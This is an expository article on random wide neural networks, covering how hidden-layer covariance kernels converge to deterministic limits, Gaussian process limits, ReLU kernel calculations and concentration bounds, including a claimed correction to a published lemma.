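# When the covariance matrices inside a wide random neural network stop being random

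## Random networks and the covariance matrix of a hidden layer

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each result. Training adjusts the weights and biases, and in practice almost always starts from random weights. As Hanin (2021) points out in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, a theory of random networks is therefore a theory of the initial conditions for training.

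When several inputs pass through a random network, a matrix with one row and one column per input can record how similarly the units of a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) respond to each pair. Redrawing the weights changes the matrix, but only slightly if the layers are very wide, and in the limit of infinite width every draw gives the same matrix. Each layer's matrix depends on the matrix of the layer below, which is also random, and this complicates the proof.

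### Two kinds of network

The notation here stays close to that of Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*. There are $P$ inputs, $L$ hidden layers of widths $n_1,\dots,n_L$, an input of dimension $n_0$ and an output of dimension $n_{L+1}$. In a fully connected network every unit receives every number from the layer below. Write $y^0(x)=x$ for the input and then, for $l=0,\dots,L$,

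$$z^l_i(x)=b^l_i+\sum_{j=1}^{n_l}W^l_{ij}\,y^l_j(x),\qquad y^{l+1}_i(x)=\phi\big(z^l_i(x)\big).$$

The $z$'s are pre-activations, the $y$'s are activations, and $\phi$ is the nonlinearity. The network's output is $z^L$, to which no nonlinearity applies. (Names vary between papers: some authors call $z$ the activation.) All weights and biases are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero:

$$W^l_{ij}\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma_w^2}{n_l}\right),\qquad b^l_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_b^2).$$

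A weight's variance is thus inversely proportional to the width of the layer it takes input from. The numerical examples below use the ReLU nonlinearity, $\phi(u)=\max(u,0)$, with $\sigma_w^2=2$ and no biases.

Convolutional networks suit inputs with a spatial layout. In one dimension, an input has $n_0$ numbers at each of $d$ positions, or pixels. A filter spanning $2k+1$ neighbouring pixels slides along the input and applies the same weights at every stop:

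$$z^l_{i,\alpha}(x)=b^l_i+\sum_{j=1}^{n_l}\sum_{\beta=-k}^{k}W^l_{ij,\beta}\,y^l_{j,\alpha+\beta}(x),\qquad W^l_{ij,\beta}\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\frac{v_\beta\,\sigma_w^2}{n_l}\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the pixel, positions wrap around at the ends, and the fractions $v_\beta$, which add up to 1, divide the variance across the filter. Novak and colleagues use equal fractions in their experiments. A channel is one unit in a fully connected layer and one filter's output map in a convolutional layer. The width of either kind of layer is its number of channels. Setting $d=1$ and $k=0$ gives the fully connected network.

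### The hidden-layer kernel

The hidden-layer kernel $K^l$ is the average over channels of the product of activations on two inputs:

$$K^l(x,x')=\frac{1}{n_l}\sum_{i=1}^{n_l}y^l_i(x)\,y^l_i(x').$$

The covariance matrix of a hidden layer is computed here without the usual subtraction of means. In a convolutional network it also has two pixel indices, so for $P$ signals of $d$ pixels it has $Pd$ rows rather than $P$. Its size does not depend on the width. Two signals of 100 pixels give a $200\times200$ matrix however many channels the layer has.

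Take two inputs, $x=(1,0)$ and $x'=(0,1)$, and a first hidden layer of three units. With $n_0=2$ the weights have variance $2/2=1$. Since each input picks out one column of the weight matrix, the pre-activations are simply the weights. One possible draw is this:

| Unit | $z^0(x)$ | $z^0(x')$ | $y^1(x)$ | $y^1(x')$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

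The three distinct entries of the kernel are $(1+0+4)/3$ for $x$ with itself, $(1+0+0)/3$ for the pair, and $(1+0.25+0)/3$ for $x'$ with itself:

$$K^1=\begin{pmatrix}1.67&0.33\\0.33&0.42\end{pmatrix}.$$

Another draw, with pre-activations $(0.5,-1,-0.5)$ on $x$ and $(1,1,-2)$ on $x'$, gives diagonal entries 0.08 and 0.67 and an off-diagonal entry of 0.17, so the kernel at width three clearly varies from draw to draw.

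Every such matrix is positive semi-definite, which means that $a^\top K a\ge 0$ for every vector $a$. This holds for $K^l$ because $a^\top K^l a$ is the average over channels of the squares $\big(\sum_p a_p\,y^l_i(x_p)\big)^2$. A matrix can be the covariance of a Gaussian vector exactly when it is positive semi-definite, and the next layer uses $K^l$ as such a covariance.

This is where the $1/n_l$ in the weight variance comes in. With the activations $y^l$ held fixed, a pre-activation in the next layer is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian weights. Without biases its variance is

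$$\sum_{j=1}^{n_l}\frac{\sigma_w^2}{n_l}\,y^l_j(x)^2=\sigma_w^2\,K^l(x,x).$$

The factor $1/n_l$ turns a sum over channels into an average. In the example, the variance for $x$ is $2\times1.67=3.33$. If the weight variance were 2 at every width, the variance for $x$ would be 10 at width three and about 3,000 at width 3,000. If the weight variance were $2/n_l^2$, the variance for $x$ would shrink towards zero as the width grew. Only the $1/n_l$ scaling keeps it finite and non-zero, so that a law of averages can apply.

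Two maps describe the passage from one kernel to the next. The first, $\mathcal A$, turns the kernel of a layer into the covariance of the next pre-activations. The second, $\mathcal C$, turns that covariance into the expected next kernel:

$$\mathcal A(K)(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2K(x,x'),\qquad \mathcal C(K)(x,x')=\mathbb E_{u\sim\mathcal N(0,K)}\big[\phi(u(x))\,\phi(u(x'))\big].$$

In a convolutional network, $\mathcal A$ also shifts both pixel indices of $K$ by $\beta$ and averages the results over the filter with weights $v_\beta$. For the toy inputs, $K^0$ has $1/2$ on the diagonal and zero elsewhere, and $\mathcal A(K^0)$ is the identity matrix. Applying $\mathcal C$ then gives a matrix with $1/2$ on the diagonal, because ReLU discards half of a symmetric distribution, and $1/(2\pi)\approx0.16$ elsewhere. Both draws above scatter around this matrix.

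### The weak law of large numbers

Chebyshev's inequality bounds the chance that a random variable $V$ with finite variance lands far from its mean:

$$\Pr\big(|V-\mathbb E V|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le\frac{\operatorname{Var}V}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

It holds because the squared deviation is at least $\varepsilon^2$ whenever that event happens, so the average squared deviation is at least $\varepsilon^2$ times the event's probability. Now let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be independent with common mean $\mu$ and common finite variance $s^2$, and let $\bar X_n$ be their average. By the weak law of large numbers, $\Pr(|\bar X_n-\mu|\ge\varepsilon)\to0$ as $n\to\infty$, for every $\varepsilon>0$. The proof takes two lines:

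$$\operatorname{Var}\bar X_n=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\operatorname{Var}X_i=\frac{s^2}{n},$$

$$\Pr\big(|\bar X_n-\mu|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le\frac{s^2}{n\varepsilon^2}\to0.$$

Independence does its work in the first line only, where it removes the covariances between different terms. Uncorrelated terms would do as well, and so would terms whose average covariance fades as $n$ grows. (For independent, identically distributed terms a finite mean is already enough, by a longer proof.)

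In the toy network the entry $K^1(x,x)$ is an average of $n_1$ independent copies of $\phi(u)^2$ with $u$ standard normal. Each copy has mean $1/2$ and variance $5/4$, so by Chebyshev's inequality the chance that the entry differs from $1/2$ by 0.1 or more is at most $125/n_1$. This bound is useless at width three, where it exceeds 1, and falls to 10 per cent at width 1,250. It is a loose bound, since a normal approximation gives a chance of about 0.2 per cent at width 1,250.

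The weak law gives convergence in probability, which means that the chance of missing the limit by more than any fixed amount goes to zero. It applies to one entry of the kernel at a time, but as Novak and colleagues note, this is enough for the whole matrix, because the matrix has a fixed, finite number of entries and the chance that at least one of them misses is at most the sum of the separate chances.

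Convergence in distribution is weaker, requiring only that $\mathbb E f(V_n)\to\mathbb E f(V)$ for every bounded continuous function $f$. The values of $V_n$ need not approach $V$. For example, if $V$ is standard normal, the sequence $-V,-V,-V,\dots$ converges to $V$ in distribution because $-V$ is also standard normal, but the distance between them, $2|V|$, never shrinks. Convergence in probability implies convergence in distribution, and the reverse holds when the limit is constant. We need both notions because, as the layers of a random network widen, the kernel of a layer approaches a fixed matrix, while the network's output stays random and converges only in distribution.

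### Gaussian processes and a short history

That distribution is a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs form a Gaussian vector. If the mean is zero, the covariance function determines its distribution, and every symmetric positive semi-definite function is the covariance of such a process. A random network with a Gaussian process limit can therefore be described statistically by one deterministic matrix for each set of inputs. In the deep case, that matrix is $\mathcal A$ applied to the limit of $K^L$.

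Radford Neal found the connection for networks with one hidden layer, in work published as a book in 1996. With the inputs fixed, the units of that layer are independent and identically distributed, and the output is a sum over them, so by the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian as the layer widens. In *Computing with infinite networks*, Williams called this an existence proof because it left the covariance function unspecified, and he worked out the function for particular nonlinearities.

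Extending the result to deep networks took two more decades. Cho and Saul published the correct layer-by-layer recursion in 2009, but Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, call their argument for it erroneous. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, derived the limit by sending the widths to infinity one layer at a time. Matthews and colleagues let all the hidden layers grow together, each at its own rate, which they consider closer to practice. Novak and colleagues extended the result to convolutional networks with many channels, and weakened the conditions on the nonlinearity and the growth rates. Greg Yang later used Tensor Programs, his formal language for describing network computations, to cover recurrent networks, attention and batch normalisation.

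The most direct use of the limit is prediction without training. Let $K$ now stand for the covariance function of the limiting process. Given training inputs $\mathcal D$ with targets $t$ and observation noise of variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, the Bayesian prediction of an infinitely wide network at a new input $x^*$ has mean

$$K_{x^*,\mathcal D}\,\big(K_{\mathcal D,\mathcal D}+\sigma_\varepsilon^2I\big)^{-1}t,$$

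which is ordinary linear algebra, at a cost that grows as the cube of the number of training examples. Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, list further uses, such as compressing a large dataset into a handful of synthetic examples and ranking architectures without training them.

Practitioners encounter the theory mostly when choosing an initialisation. The same recursion for $K^l$ predicts whether signals will explode or die out with depth, and *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026) lists stable schemes such as He initialisation, the $2/\text{width}$ rule used in the calculations here, among the main practical results. Researchers have since extended this work to transformers, the architecture behind language models, as in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in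 Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026). *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (2026) uses the infinite-width kernel to study which tasks suit a transformer. Physicists also use the infinite-width limit. In *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, Halverson (2026) defines field theories by a network architecture and a distribution over its parameters, so that the covariance of the outputs becomes a two-point correlation function.

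The application with the most money behind it, the maximal update parametrisation (µP), is only indirectly related. It also came from Tensor Programs, and is a set of scaling rules under which a learning rate tuned on a small network carries over to a large one. According to *σTransfer* (2026), µP's inventors tuned a 40-million-parameter model and moved the settings to a 6.7-billion-parameter language model, with a search that used about 7 per cent as much compute as one full training run. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) cites empirical studies up to 10 billion parameters. But µP is designed for a different infinite-width limit, in which training keeps changing the hidden layers.

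In the Gaussian process limit, a hidden layer's internal representations do not change with the task. Neal found the limit disappointing for this reason, and researchers still raise the complaint. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, stress that these representations do not depend on the training targets, and treat the limiting process as a baseline for theories of feature learning. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, place it among the solvable limits that give sharp predictions, but only in a "lazy" regime. Novak and colleagues had seen a sign of this limitation in their experiments, where the best trained convolutional networks without pooling (averaging over pixels) beat their Gaussian process counterparts by a clear margin.

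### Two claims

All of this rests on the kernel of the last hidden layer becoming deterministic. Novak and colleagues reach that conclusion through two statements that look alike. The first concerns a single layer. Fix any positive semi-definite matrix as the value of $K^{l-1}$. Then, under weak restrictions on $\phi$,

$$\big(K^l\mid K^{l-1}\big)\xrightarrow{\;P\;}(\mathcal C\circ\mathcal A)(K^{l-1})\qquad\text{as } n_l\to\infty,$$

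where $P$ over the arrow stands for convergence in probability. This is a conditional limit: only layer $l$ widens, and the kernel below it does not move.

The second claim concerns the last hidden layer and holds nothing fixed except the inputs:

$$K^L\xrightarrow{\;P\;}K^L_\infty=(\mathcal C\circ\mathcal A)^L(K^0)\qquad\text{as }\min(n_1,\dots,n_L)\to\infty.$$

Here every hidden layer must widen, but the widths can grow at any relative rates. The conditions on $\phi$ are slightly stronger, requiring it to be absolutely continuous with a derivative that grows no faster than an exponential.

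## One layer: channels that are independent once the layer below is fixed

The conditional limit follows from the weak law of large numbers, whose simplest proof needs independent terms. The terms here are the products $\phi(z^l_i(x))\,\phi(z^l_i(x'))$, one for each channel $i$ of layer $l+1$. They are not independent in general, because they all depend on the same random activations in layer $l$. But once those activations are fixed, the only randomness left in each channel comes from its own weights and bias, which it shares with no other channel, so the products are independent.

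### An exact result at every width

Suppose the activations $y^l$ have fixed values. Every pre-activation $z^l_i(x)$ is then a linear combination of Gaussian weights and a Gaussian bias, so the pre-activations of all channels on all inputs are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Their covariances are

$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(z^l_i(x),z^l_{i'}(x')\mid y^l\big)=\delta_{ii'}\Big[\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{n_l}\sum_{j=1}^{n_l}y^l_j(x)\,y^l_j(x')\Big]=\delta_{ii'}\,\mathcal A(K^l)(x,x'),$$

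where $\delta_{ii'}$ is 1 if $i=i'$ and 0 otherwise. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance implies independence. The $n_{l+1}$ channels are therefore independent draws from a single Gaussian distribution with covariance $\mathcal A(K^l)$. This holds at any width, even if layer $l$ has only one unit.

The activations enter the formula only through $K^l$. In the three-unit example above, the activations on $x$ were $(1,0,2)$. The vector $(\sqrt5,0,0)$ has the same sum of squares, hence the same kernel value $5/3$, and on that input it would give next-layer pre-activations with the same distribution, $\mathcal N(0,10/3)$. As Novak and colleagues observe, it follows that fixing $K^l$ alone has the same effect as fixing all of $y^l$:

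$$\big(z^l_i\mid K^l\big)\sim\mathcal N\big(0,\mathcal A(K^l)\big)\quad\text{independently for } i=1,\dots,n_{l+1}.$$

(With non-Gaussian weights the channels are still independent given $y^l$, but the kernel no longer determines their distribution.)

In a convolutional network, the channels are independent given $K^l$, but the pixels within a channel are not, because a filter applies the same weights at every position. A layer of 64 filters over 100 pixels therefore has 6,400 activations but gives only 64 independent terms for each entry of the kernel.

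Since $K^{l+1}$ is a function of these channels, its distribution given everything below depends only on $K^l$. The kernels $K^0,K^1,\dots,K^L$ thus form a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next value depends on the past only through the present one. Bassetti, De Palma and Ladelli (2026), in *Large Deviation Principles for Convolutional Bayesian Neural Networks*, state this for a broad class of convolutional networks, with any padding, stride or pooling, and recover fully connected networks as a special case. In the notation used here, one step of the chain goes from $K^l=K$ to

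$$K^{l+1}=\frac1{n_{l+1}}\sum_{i=1}^{n_{l+1}}\phi(u_i)\,\phi(u_i)^\top,\qquad u_i\sim\mathcal N\big(0,\mathcal A(K)\big)\ \text{independent},$$

with $\phi$ acting on each component of the vector $u_i$. The starting point $K^0$ is not random, since it depends only on the inputs. (Bassetti and colleagues track the covariance of the pre-activations instead of $K^l$, and leave out biases. The chain has the same structure.)

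For a ReLU network with a single input, the step has an explicit distribution. Write $k$ for the value of $K^l(x,x)$ and $n$ for the width of layer $l+1$. Each pre-activation has variance $2k$ and is positive with probability one half, so the number $N$ of active units follows a binomial distribution with $n$ trials. The squares of the active pre-activations add up to $2k$ times a chi-squared variable with $N$ degrees of freedom:

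$$K^{l+1}=\frac{2k}{n}\,\chi^2_N,\qquad N\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(n,\tfrac12).$$

A layer of width 10,000 above another of the same width has 100 million incoming weights, but simulating its kernel on one input takes two random numbers.

The mean and variance follow from a single term $\phi(u)^2$ with $u\sim\mathcal N(0,2k)$. ReLU halves the mean square, so the mean is $\tfrac12\cdot2k=k$. The fourth moment of a Gaussian is three times the square of its variance, so the mean of $\phi(u)^4$ is $\tfrac12\cdot3\,(2k)^2=6k^2$. One term therefore has variance $6k^2-k^2=5k^2$, and

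$$\mathbb E\big[K^{l+1}\mid K^l=k\big]=k,\qquad \operatorname{Var}\big[K^{l+1}\mid K^l=k\big]=\frac{5k^2}{n}.$$

Of the 5 in the numerator, 4 comes from the varying sizes of the active units and 1 from their varying number.

### Dependence without the conditioning

If the kernel below is not held fixed, two channels of the same layer are still uncorrelated but not independent. They are uncorrelated because the product of their pre-activations has conditional mean zero at every value of $K^l$. They are dependent because both pre-activations are likely to be large in magnitude when $K^l(x,x)$ is large and small when it is small. In the extreme case of a ReLU layer with one unit, that unit is inactive half the time, and then every pre-activation in the next layer is exactly zero. Two of them are both zero with probability $1/2$, whereas independence would give $1/4$.

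This dependence is easy to overlook because the weights into different channels are independent. According to Hanin, Neal overlooked it on page 38 of *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, the thesis that established the Gaussian process limit, when he inferred that two outputs of a network are independent because the weights into them are. The outputs are dependent at finite width but become independent in the infinite-width limit, so the mistake does not affect the limiting process.

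The size of the effect is easy to calculate in the setting Neal studied, a network with one hidden layer and two outputs. Let the hidden layer have $n$ ReLU units, and let $k=K^0(x,x)$. Given $K^1$, the outputs $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent with variance $2K^1$, so the covariance of their squares comes entirely from the variation in $K^1$:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(z_1^2,z_2^2)=\operatorname{Var}(2K^1)=\frac{20k^2}{n}.$$

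The variance of one square is

$$\operatorname{Var}(z_1^2)=3\,\mathbb E\big[(2K^1)^2\big]-\big(\mathbb E[2K^1]\big)^2=12k^2\Big(1+\frac5n\Big)-4k^2=8k^2+\frac{60k^2}{n}.$$

Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation

$$\operatorname{Corr}(z_1^2,z_2^2)=\frac{5}{2n+15}.$$

This is $1/7$ at width 10 and about 0.0025 at width 1,000.

Squares are only one way to detect the dependence. Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard (2021), in *Dependence between Bayesian neural network units*, compared the probability that two pre-activations exceed thresholds $a$ and $b$ together with the product of the separate probabilities:

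$$\Delta(a,b)=\Pr(z_1\ge a,\,z_2\ge b)-\Pr(z_1\ge a)\Pr(z_2\ge b).$$

In the first layer of pre-activations, $\Delta$ is zero because the inputs are fixed. In later layers, it is non-negative when $a$ and $b$ have the same sign and non-positive when their signs differ. The Gaussian case shows why. Given $K^l$, the chance of exceeding a positive threshold rises with the variance $2K^l$, and the chance of exceeding a negative threshold falls. $\Delta$ is the covariance of two such conditional probabilities, and two functions of one random variable have non-negative covariance if both rise or both fall with it.

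Standard measures of association do not detect this dependence. Vladimirova and colleagues proved that Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho, which measure correlation between ranks, are zero for these units. Flipping the sign of all the weights into one channel leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so any measure that changes sign with the flip must be zero. They also sampled ReLU networks of two to four hidden layers, with 2, 5 or 10 units per layer, drawing the weights 100,000 times for one fixed input. The estimated $\Delta$ had the predicted sign in all four quadrants and shrank as the layers widened.

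### The weak law for one layer

Conditioning on $K^l$ makes the channels independent, so each entry of $K^{l+1}$ is an average of $n_{l+1}$ independent and identically distributed terms with mean $\mathcal C(\mathcal A(K^l))(x,x')$. If that mean is finite, the entry converges to it in probability as $n_{l+1}\to\infty$ by the weak law of large numbers, which proves the conditional limit. The expected kernel given $K^l$ equals $(\mathcal C\circ\mathcal A)(K^l)$ at every width, so widening the layer changes only the scatter around it.

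In a convolutional network, $\mathcal A$ shifts both pixel indices by the same $\beta$ because weights at different positions in the filter are independent, which eliminates the cross terms. Entries with $\alpha=\alpha'$ therefore depend only on other entries with $\alpha=\alpha'$, and $\mathcal C$ preserves this property. As Novak and colleagues point out, a network that flattens its last convolutional layer into a vector needs only these entries for its limiting covariance. Storage then grows as $P^2d$ instead of $P^2d^2$, which is a factor of 1,024 less for images of $32\times32$ pixels. Global average pooling also needs the entries with $\alpha\neq\alpha'$.

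To find an entry of $\mathcal C(K)$, we need only the two variances $q$ and $q'$ of a pair of Gaussian pre-activations and the angle $\theta$ between 0 and $\pi$ whose cosine is their correlation. For ReLU, the entry has a closed form that Novak and colleagues credit to Cho and Saul:

$$\mathbb E\big[\phi(u)\,\phi(u')\big]=\frac{\sqrt{qq'}}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big).$$

The formula follows from a calculation in the plane. Let a standard Gaussian point lie at distance $r$ from the origin in direction $\psi$, and let $u=\sqrt q\,r\cos\psi$ and $u'=\sqrt{q'}\,r\cos(\psi-\theta)$. These have the right variances and correlation, and both are positive only when $\psi$ lies in a wedge of angle $\pi-\theta$. The mean of $r^2$ is 2, and the integral of $\cos\psi\cos(\psi-\theta)$ over the wedge is $\tfrac12\big(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big)$. The formula is the product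 of these two values and $\sqrt{qq'}$, divided by $2\pi$ because the direction is uniform. It equals $q/2$ at $\theta=0$ when the variances are equal, $\sqrt{qq'}/(2\pi)$ at $\theta=\pi/2$, and zero at $\theta=\pi$, where $u$ and $u'$ are never both positive.

We can apply this to the kernel that the three-unit layer produced, with exact entries $5/3$, $1/3$ and $5/12$. Doubling them gives pre-activation variances $10/3$ and $5/6$ and covariance $2/3$, hence a correlation of 0.4 and an angle of 1.16 radians. The formula then gives

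$$(\mathcal C\circ\mathcal A)\begin{pmatrix}1.67&0.33\\0.33&0.42\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.67&0.45\\0.45&0.42\end{pmatrix}.$$

If we fix the weights of the three first-layer units and let the second layer's width go to infinity, the second layer's kernel converges to this matrix. The off-diagonal entry has grown, but the diagonal is unchanged, as it always is with weight variance 2/width and no biases.

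Chebyshev's inequality turns the ReLU variance into a bound on the error. The chance that $K^{l+1}(x,x)$ misses $k$ by 10 per cent or more is at most

$$\frac{5k^2/n}{(0.1\,k)^2}=\frac{500}{n},$$

which is 0.5 at width 1,000 and 0.05 at width 10,000. The value of $k$ cancels, so the guarantee is the same for any kernel below.

The bounds for the separate entries add up to a bound for the whole matrix, so the width needed for a guarantee grows with the number of entries. For 100 inputs, the diagonal contributes 100 bounds of $500/n$. Their sum is small enough to guarantee, with 95 per cent probability, that no diagonal entry misses by 10 per cent once the width reaches one million. Including the 4,950 distinct off-diagonal entries would raise the required width further. For an off-diagonal entry, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the mean square of $\phi(u)\phi(u')$ by $6kk'$, where $k$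 and $k'$ are the kernel values of the two inputs, so the variance of the average is at most $6kk'/n$.

### Exponential tails, and a misprint

Real networks are much better behaved than this, as Novak and colleagues acknowledge when they call the Chebyshev rate often too weak to be useful. For ReLU with one input, the explicit distribution of $K^{l+1}$ gives a sharper bound. Apply Markov's inequality to an exponential of the sum instead of its square, and choose the best exponent $t$. The chance that $K^{l+1}/k$ is at least $r$, for $r>1$, is then at most $e^{-nI(r)}$, with

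$$I(r)=\sup_{t<1/4}\Big\{rt-\log\Big(\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-4t)^{-1/2}\Big)\Big\}.$$

The same expression bounds the chance of a value at or below $r$ when $r<1$. Near $r=1$ the function is close to $(r-1)^2/10$, and it equals 0.00095 at $r=1.1$ and 0.00106 at $r=0.9$. This function is the one-input case of the single-layer rate function of Bassetti and colleagues. They prove a large deviation principle, which gives the exact exponential rate at which such probabilities shrink. The table compares the bounds for an error of 10 per cent in either direction.

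| Width of the layer | Chebyshev bound | Exponential bound | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 4,000 | 0.125 | 0.037 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.000008 |

The exponential bound is looser than Chebyshev's at width 1,000 and becomes tighter slightly above width 2,000. Its advantage is greatest with many inputs. For the diagonal entries of 100 inputs, the width that guarantees 95 per cent probability falls from one million with Chebyshev's bound to about 8,400 with the exponential bound, because the required width depends on the number of entries only through its logarithm.

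Novak and colleagues give a general bound of this type for any nonlinearity of at most linear growth, $|\phi(x)|\le a+b|x|$. The product of two activations then grows at most quadratically in Gaussian variables. Its tails are therefore no heavier than exponential, like those of a chi-squared variable, and a Bernstein inequality applies. However, the exponent printed in Lemma F.8 of their appendix is wrong. It reads

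$$-c\,\min\Big\{\frac{n^2\varepsilon^2}{(2\kappa)^2},\frac{n\varepsilon}{2\kappa}\Big\},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error and neither $c$ nor $\kappa$ depends on $n$. If this were right, integrating the bound over $\varepsilon$ would show that an entry of the kernel has a variance of order $1/n^2$. For ReLU the variance is exactly $5k^2/n$, so the $n^2$ must be a mistake.

Bernstein's inequality itself shows where the extra factor could have come from. For a sum of $n$ independent centred terms whose tails have scale $s$, the exponent for a deviation $t$ is, up to a constant, $\min\{t^2/(ns^2),\,t/s\}$. An error of $\varepsilon$ in the average is a deviation of $t=n\varepsilon$ in the sum, and the $n$ in the denominator cancels one of the two factors in $t^2$. With $s=2\kappa$, the correct statement is

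$$\Pr\Big(\big|K^{l+1}(x,x')-(\mathcal C\circ\mathcal A)(K^l)(x,x')\big|>\varepsilon\;\Big|\;K^l\Big)\le2\exp\Big(-c\,\min\Big\{\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{(2\kappa)^2},\frac{n\varepsilon}{2\kappa}\Big\}\Big).$$

The convergence theorem still holds, since its proof only needs the bound to go to zero. But the printed bound puts typical errors at order $1/n$ when they are of order $1/\sqrt n$, so anyone who used it to choose a width would choose one far too small.

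### Which nonlinearities qualify

When the kernel below is fixed, a diagonal entry of $K^{l+1}$ is an average of independent terms $\phi(u)^2$ with $u\sim\mathcal N(0,q)$, so it converges to a finite limit if and only if $\mathbb E\,\phi(u)^2$ is finite. This condition is also enough for the weak law to hold for the off-diagonal entries, because their means are then finite by Cauchy–Schwarz. Chebyshev's inequality requires a finite fourth moment $\mathbb E\,\phi(u)^4$, but it gives a rate of $1/n$.

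Every nonlinearity in common use passes both tests. If $|\phi(x)|\le ae^{b|x|}$, Novak and colleagues bound the fourth moment by $2a^4e^{8b^2q}$, which is finite for every variance $q$. The fourth moment can still be very large. For $\phi(x)=e^x$, the diagonal terms are $e^{2u}$, with mean $e^{2q}$ and mean square $e^{8q}$, so the relative variance of one term (its variance divided by its squared mean) is $e^{4q}-1$. This is about 54 at $q=1$ and nearly 3,000 at $q=2$, whereas for ReLU it is 5 at every variance. At $q=2$, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees at most a 5 per cent chance of a 10 per cent error only if the width is at least about six million. There is no exponential tail bound either, because a single channel can push the whole average above its mean by a fixed amount, and the chance of this falls roughly as $\exp(-(\log n)^2/8q)$, faster than any power of $n$ but much more slowly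 than $e^{-cn}$.

The theorem breaks down for nonlinearities that grow as fast as the Gaussian density decays. Let $\phi(x)=\exp(cx^2)$ with $c>0$. Then

$$\mathbb E\,\phi(u)^2=\mathbb E\,e^{2cu^2}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-4cq}}\qquad\text{for } q<\frac1{4c},$$

and the mean is infinite for any larger variance and at the boundary itself. The fourth moment is already infinite from $q=1/(8c)$. With $c=0.1$, Chebyshev's argument works for pre-activation variances below 1.25. Between 1.25 and 2.5 the weak law still holds, by the longer proof that requires only a finite mean. From 2.5 upwards, the diagonal entry of the kernel grows without limit as the layer widens. A conditional limit for every positive semi-definite $K^l$ is therefore impossible for this nonlinearity, because some kernels lead to variances above the threshold.

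Bassetti and colleagues come close to this boundary by allowing any continuous nonlinearity that grows no faster than $A\exp(B|x|^r)$ for some $r<2$. All moments of such a nonlinearity under a Gaussian distribution are finite, whatever the variance. The condition of Novak and colleagues corresponds to $r=1$.

### Why the weak law and not the strong one

The strong law of large numbers gives the stronger conclusion that the running averages of an infinite sequence of independent terms with a common distribution and finite mean $\mu$ converge to $\mu$ with probability one. Hanin uses this almost sure convergence for a network with one hidden layer. It applies there because we can build each wider layer by keeping the channels of the narrower one and adding new ones, so the averages all run along the same sequence.

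Networks of different widths are rarely related in this way. To compare a layer of 512 units with one of 1,024, people usually draw two separate sets of weights. If the layer below also widens, every channel above it receives new inputs and its old weights shrink, so even a channel kept from the smaller network has a different pre-activation. The kernel's terms therefore form a triangular array, with a new row for each width. Convergence in probability depends only on the kernel's distribution at each width, while almost sure convergence also depends on how draws at different widths are related, which is unnecessary to specify in a claim about random initialisation.

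For some nonlinearities the difference is real. Take $\phi(x)=\exp(0.1x^2)$ again, with a pre-activation variance of 2. The mean is finite, so along a single growing sequence of channels the kernel converges with probability one. Now draw a new layer for each width. The chance that one of the $n$ channels is large enough to spoil the average on its own shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. These chances add up to infinity over all widths, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the kernel misses its limit at infinitely many widths, with probability one. It nonetheless converges in probability, because the chance of a miss at any particular width goes to zero. (For ReLU the exponential bound has a finite sum, and separately drawn layers converge almost surely too.)

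The weak law also holds when the covariance changes with the number of channels $n$. Bassetti and colleagues prove that if a sequence of nonrandom covariance matrices $Q_n$ converges to $Q$, an average over $n$ channels with covariance $Q_n$ converges in probability to the expected value under $Q$. For example, in a ReLU network with one input, if the kernels in the layer below have values $k_n\to k$, the average has mean $k_n$ and variance $5k_n^2/n$, so it converges to $k$. The lemma doesn't cover the covariance that reaches a layer inside a network, which is random and shared by all the layer's channels.

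## Why one layer's limit does not settle the whole network

Adding channels to a layer averages out the randomness in their separate weights, but not the randomness in the kernel from the layer below, because all the channels share it. So $K^l$ can approach $(\mathcal C\circ\mathcal A)(K^{l-1})$ while that limit still varies from one draw of the network to the next.

### The variance a layer inherits

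The law of total variance separates the two sources of randomness. For any entry $V$ of $K^l$ with finite variance,

$$\operatorname{Var}V=\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Var}(V\mid K^{l-1})\big]+\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb E[V\mid K^{l-1}]\big).$$

Given $K^{l-1}$, the entry is an average of $n_l$ independent products. Write $s^2(K^{l-1})$ for the conditional variance of one product. The conditional mean is an entry of $(\mathcal C\circ\mathcal A)(K^{l-1})$, so

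$$\operatorname{Var}K^l(x,x')=\frac{1}{n_l}\,\mathbb E\big[s^2(K^{l-1})\big]+\operatorname{Var}\big[(\mathcal C\circ\mathcal A)(K^{l-1})(x,x')\big].$$

The width $n_l$ appears only in the first term. Widening layer $l$ removes that term but not the second, which comes from the layers below layer $l$.

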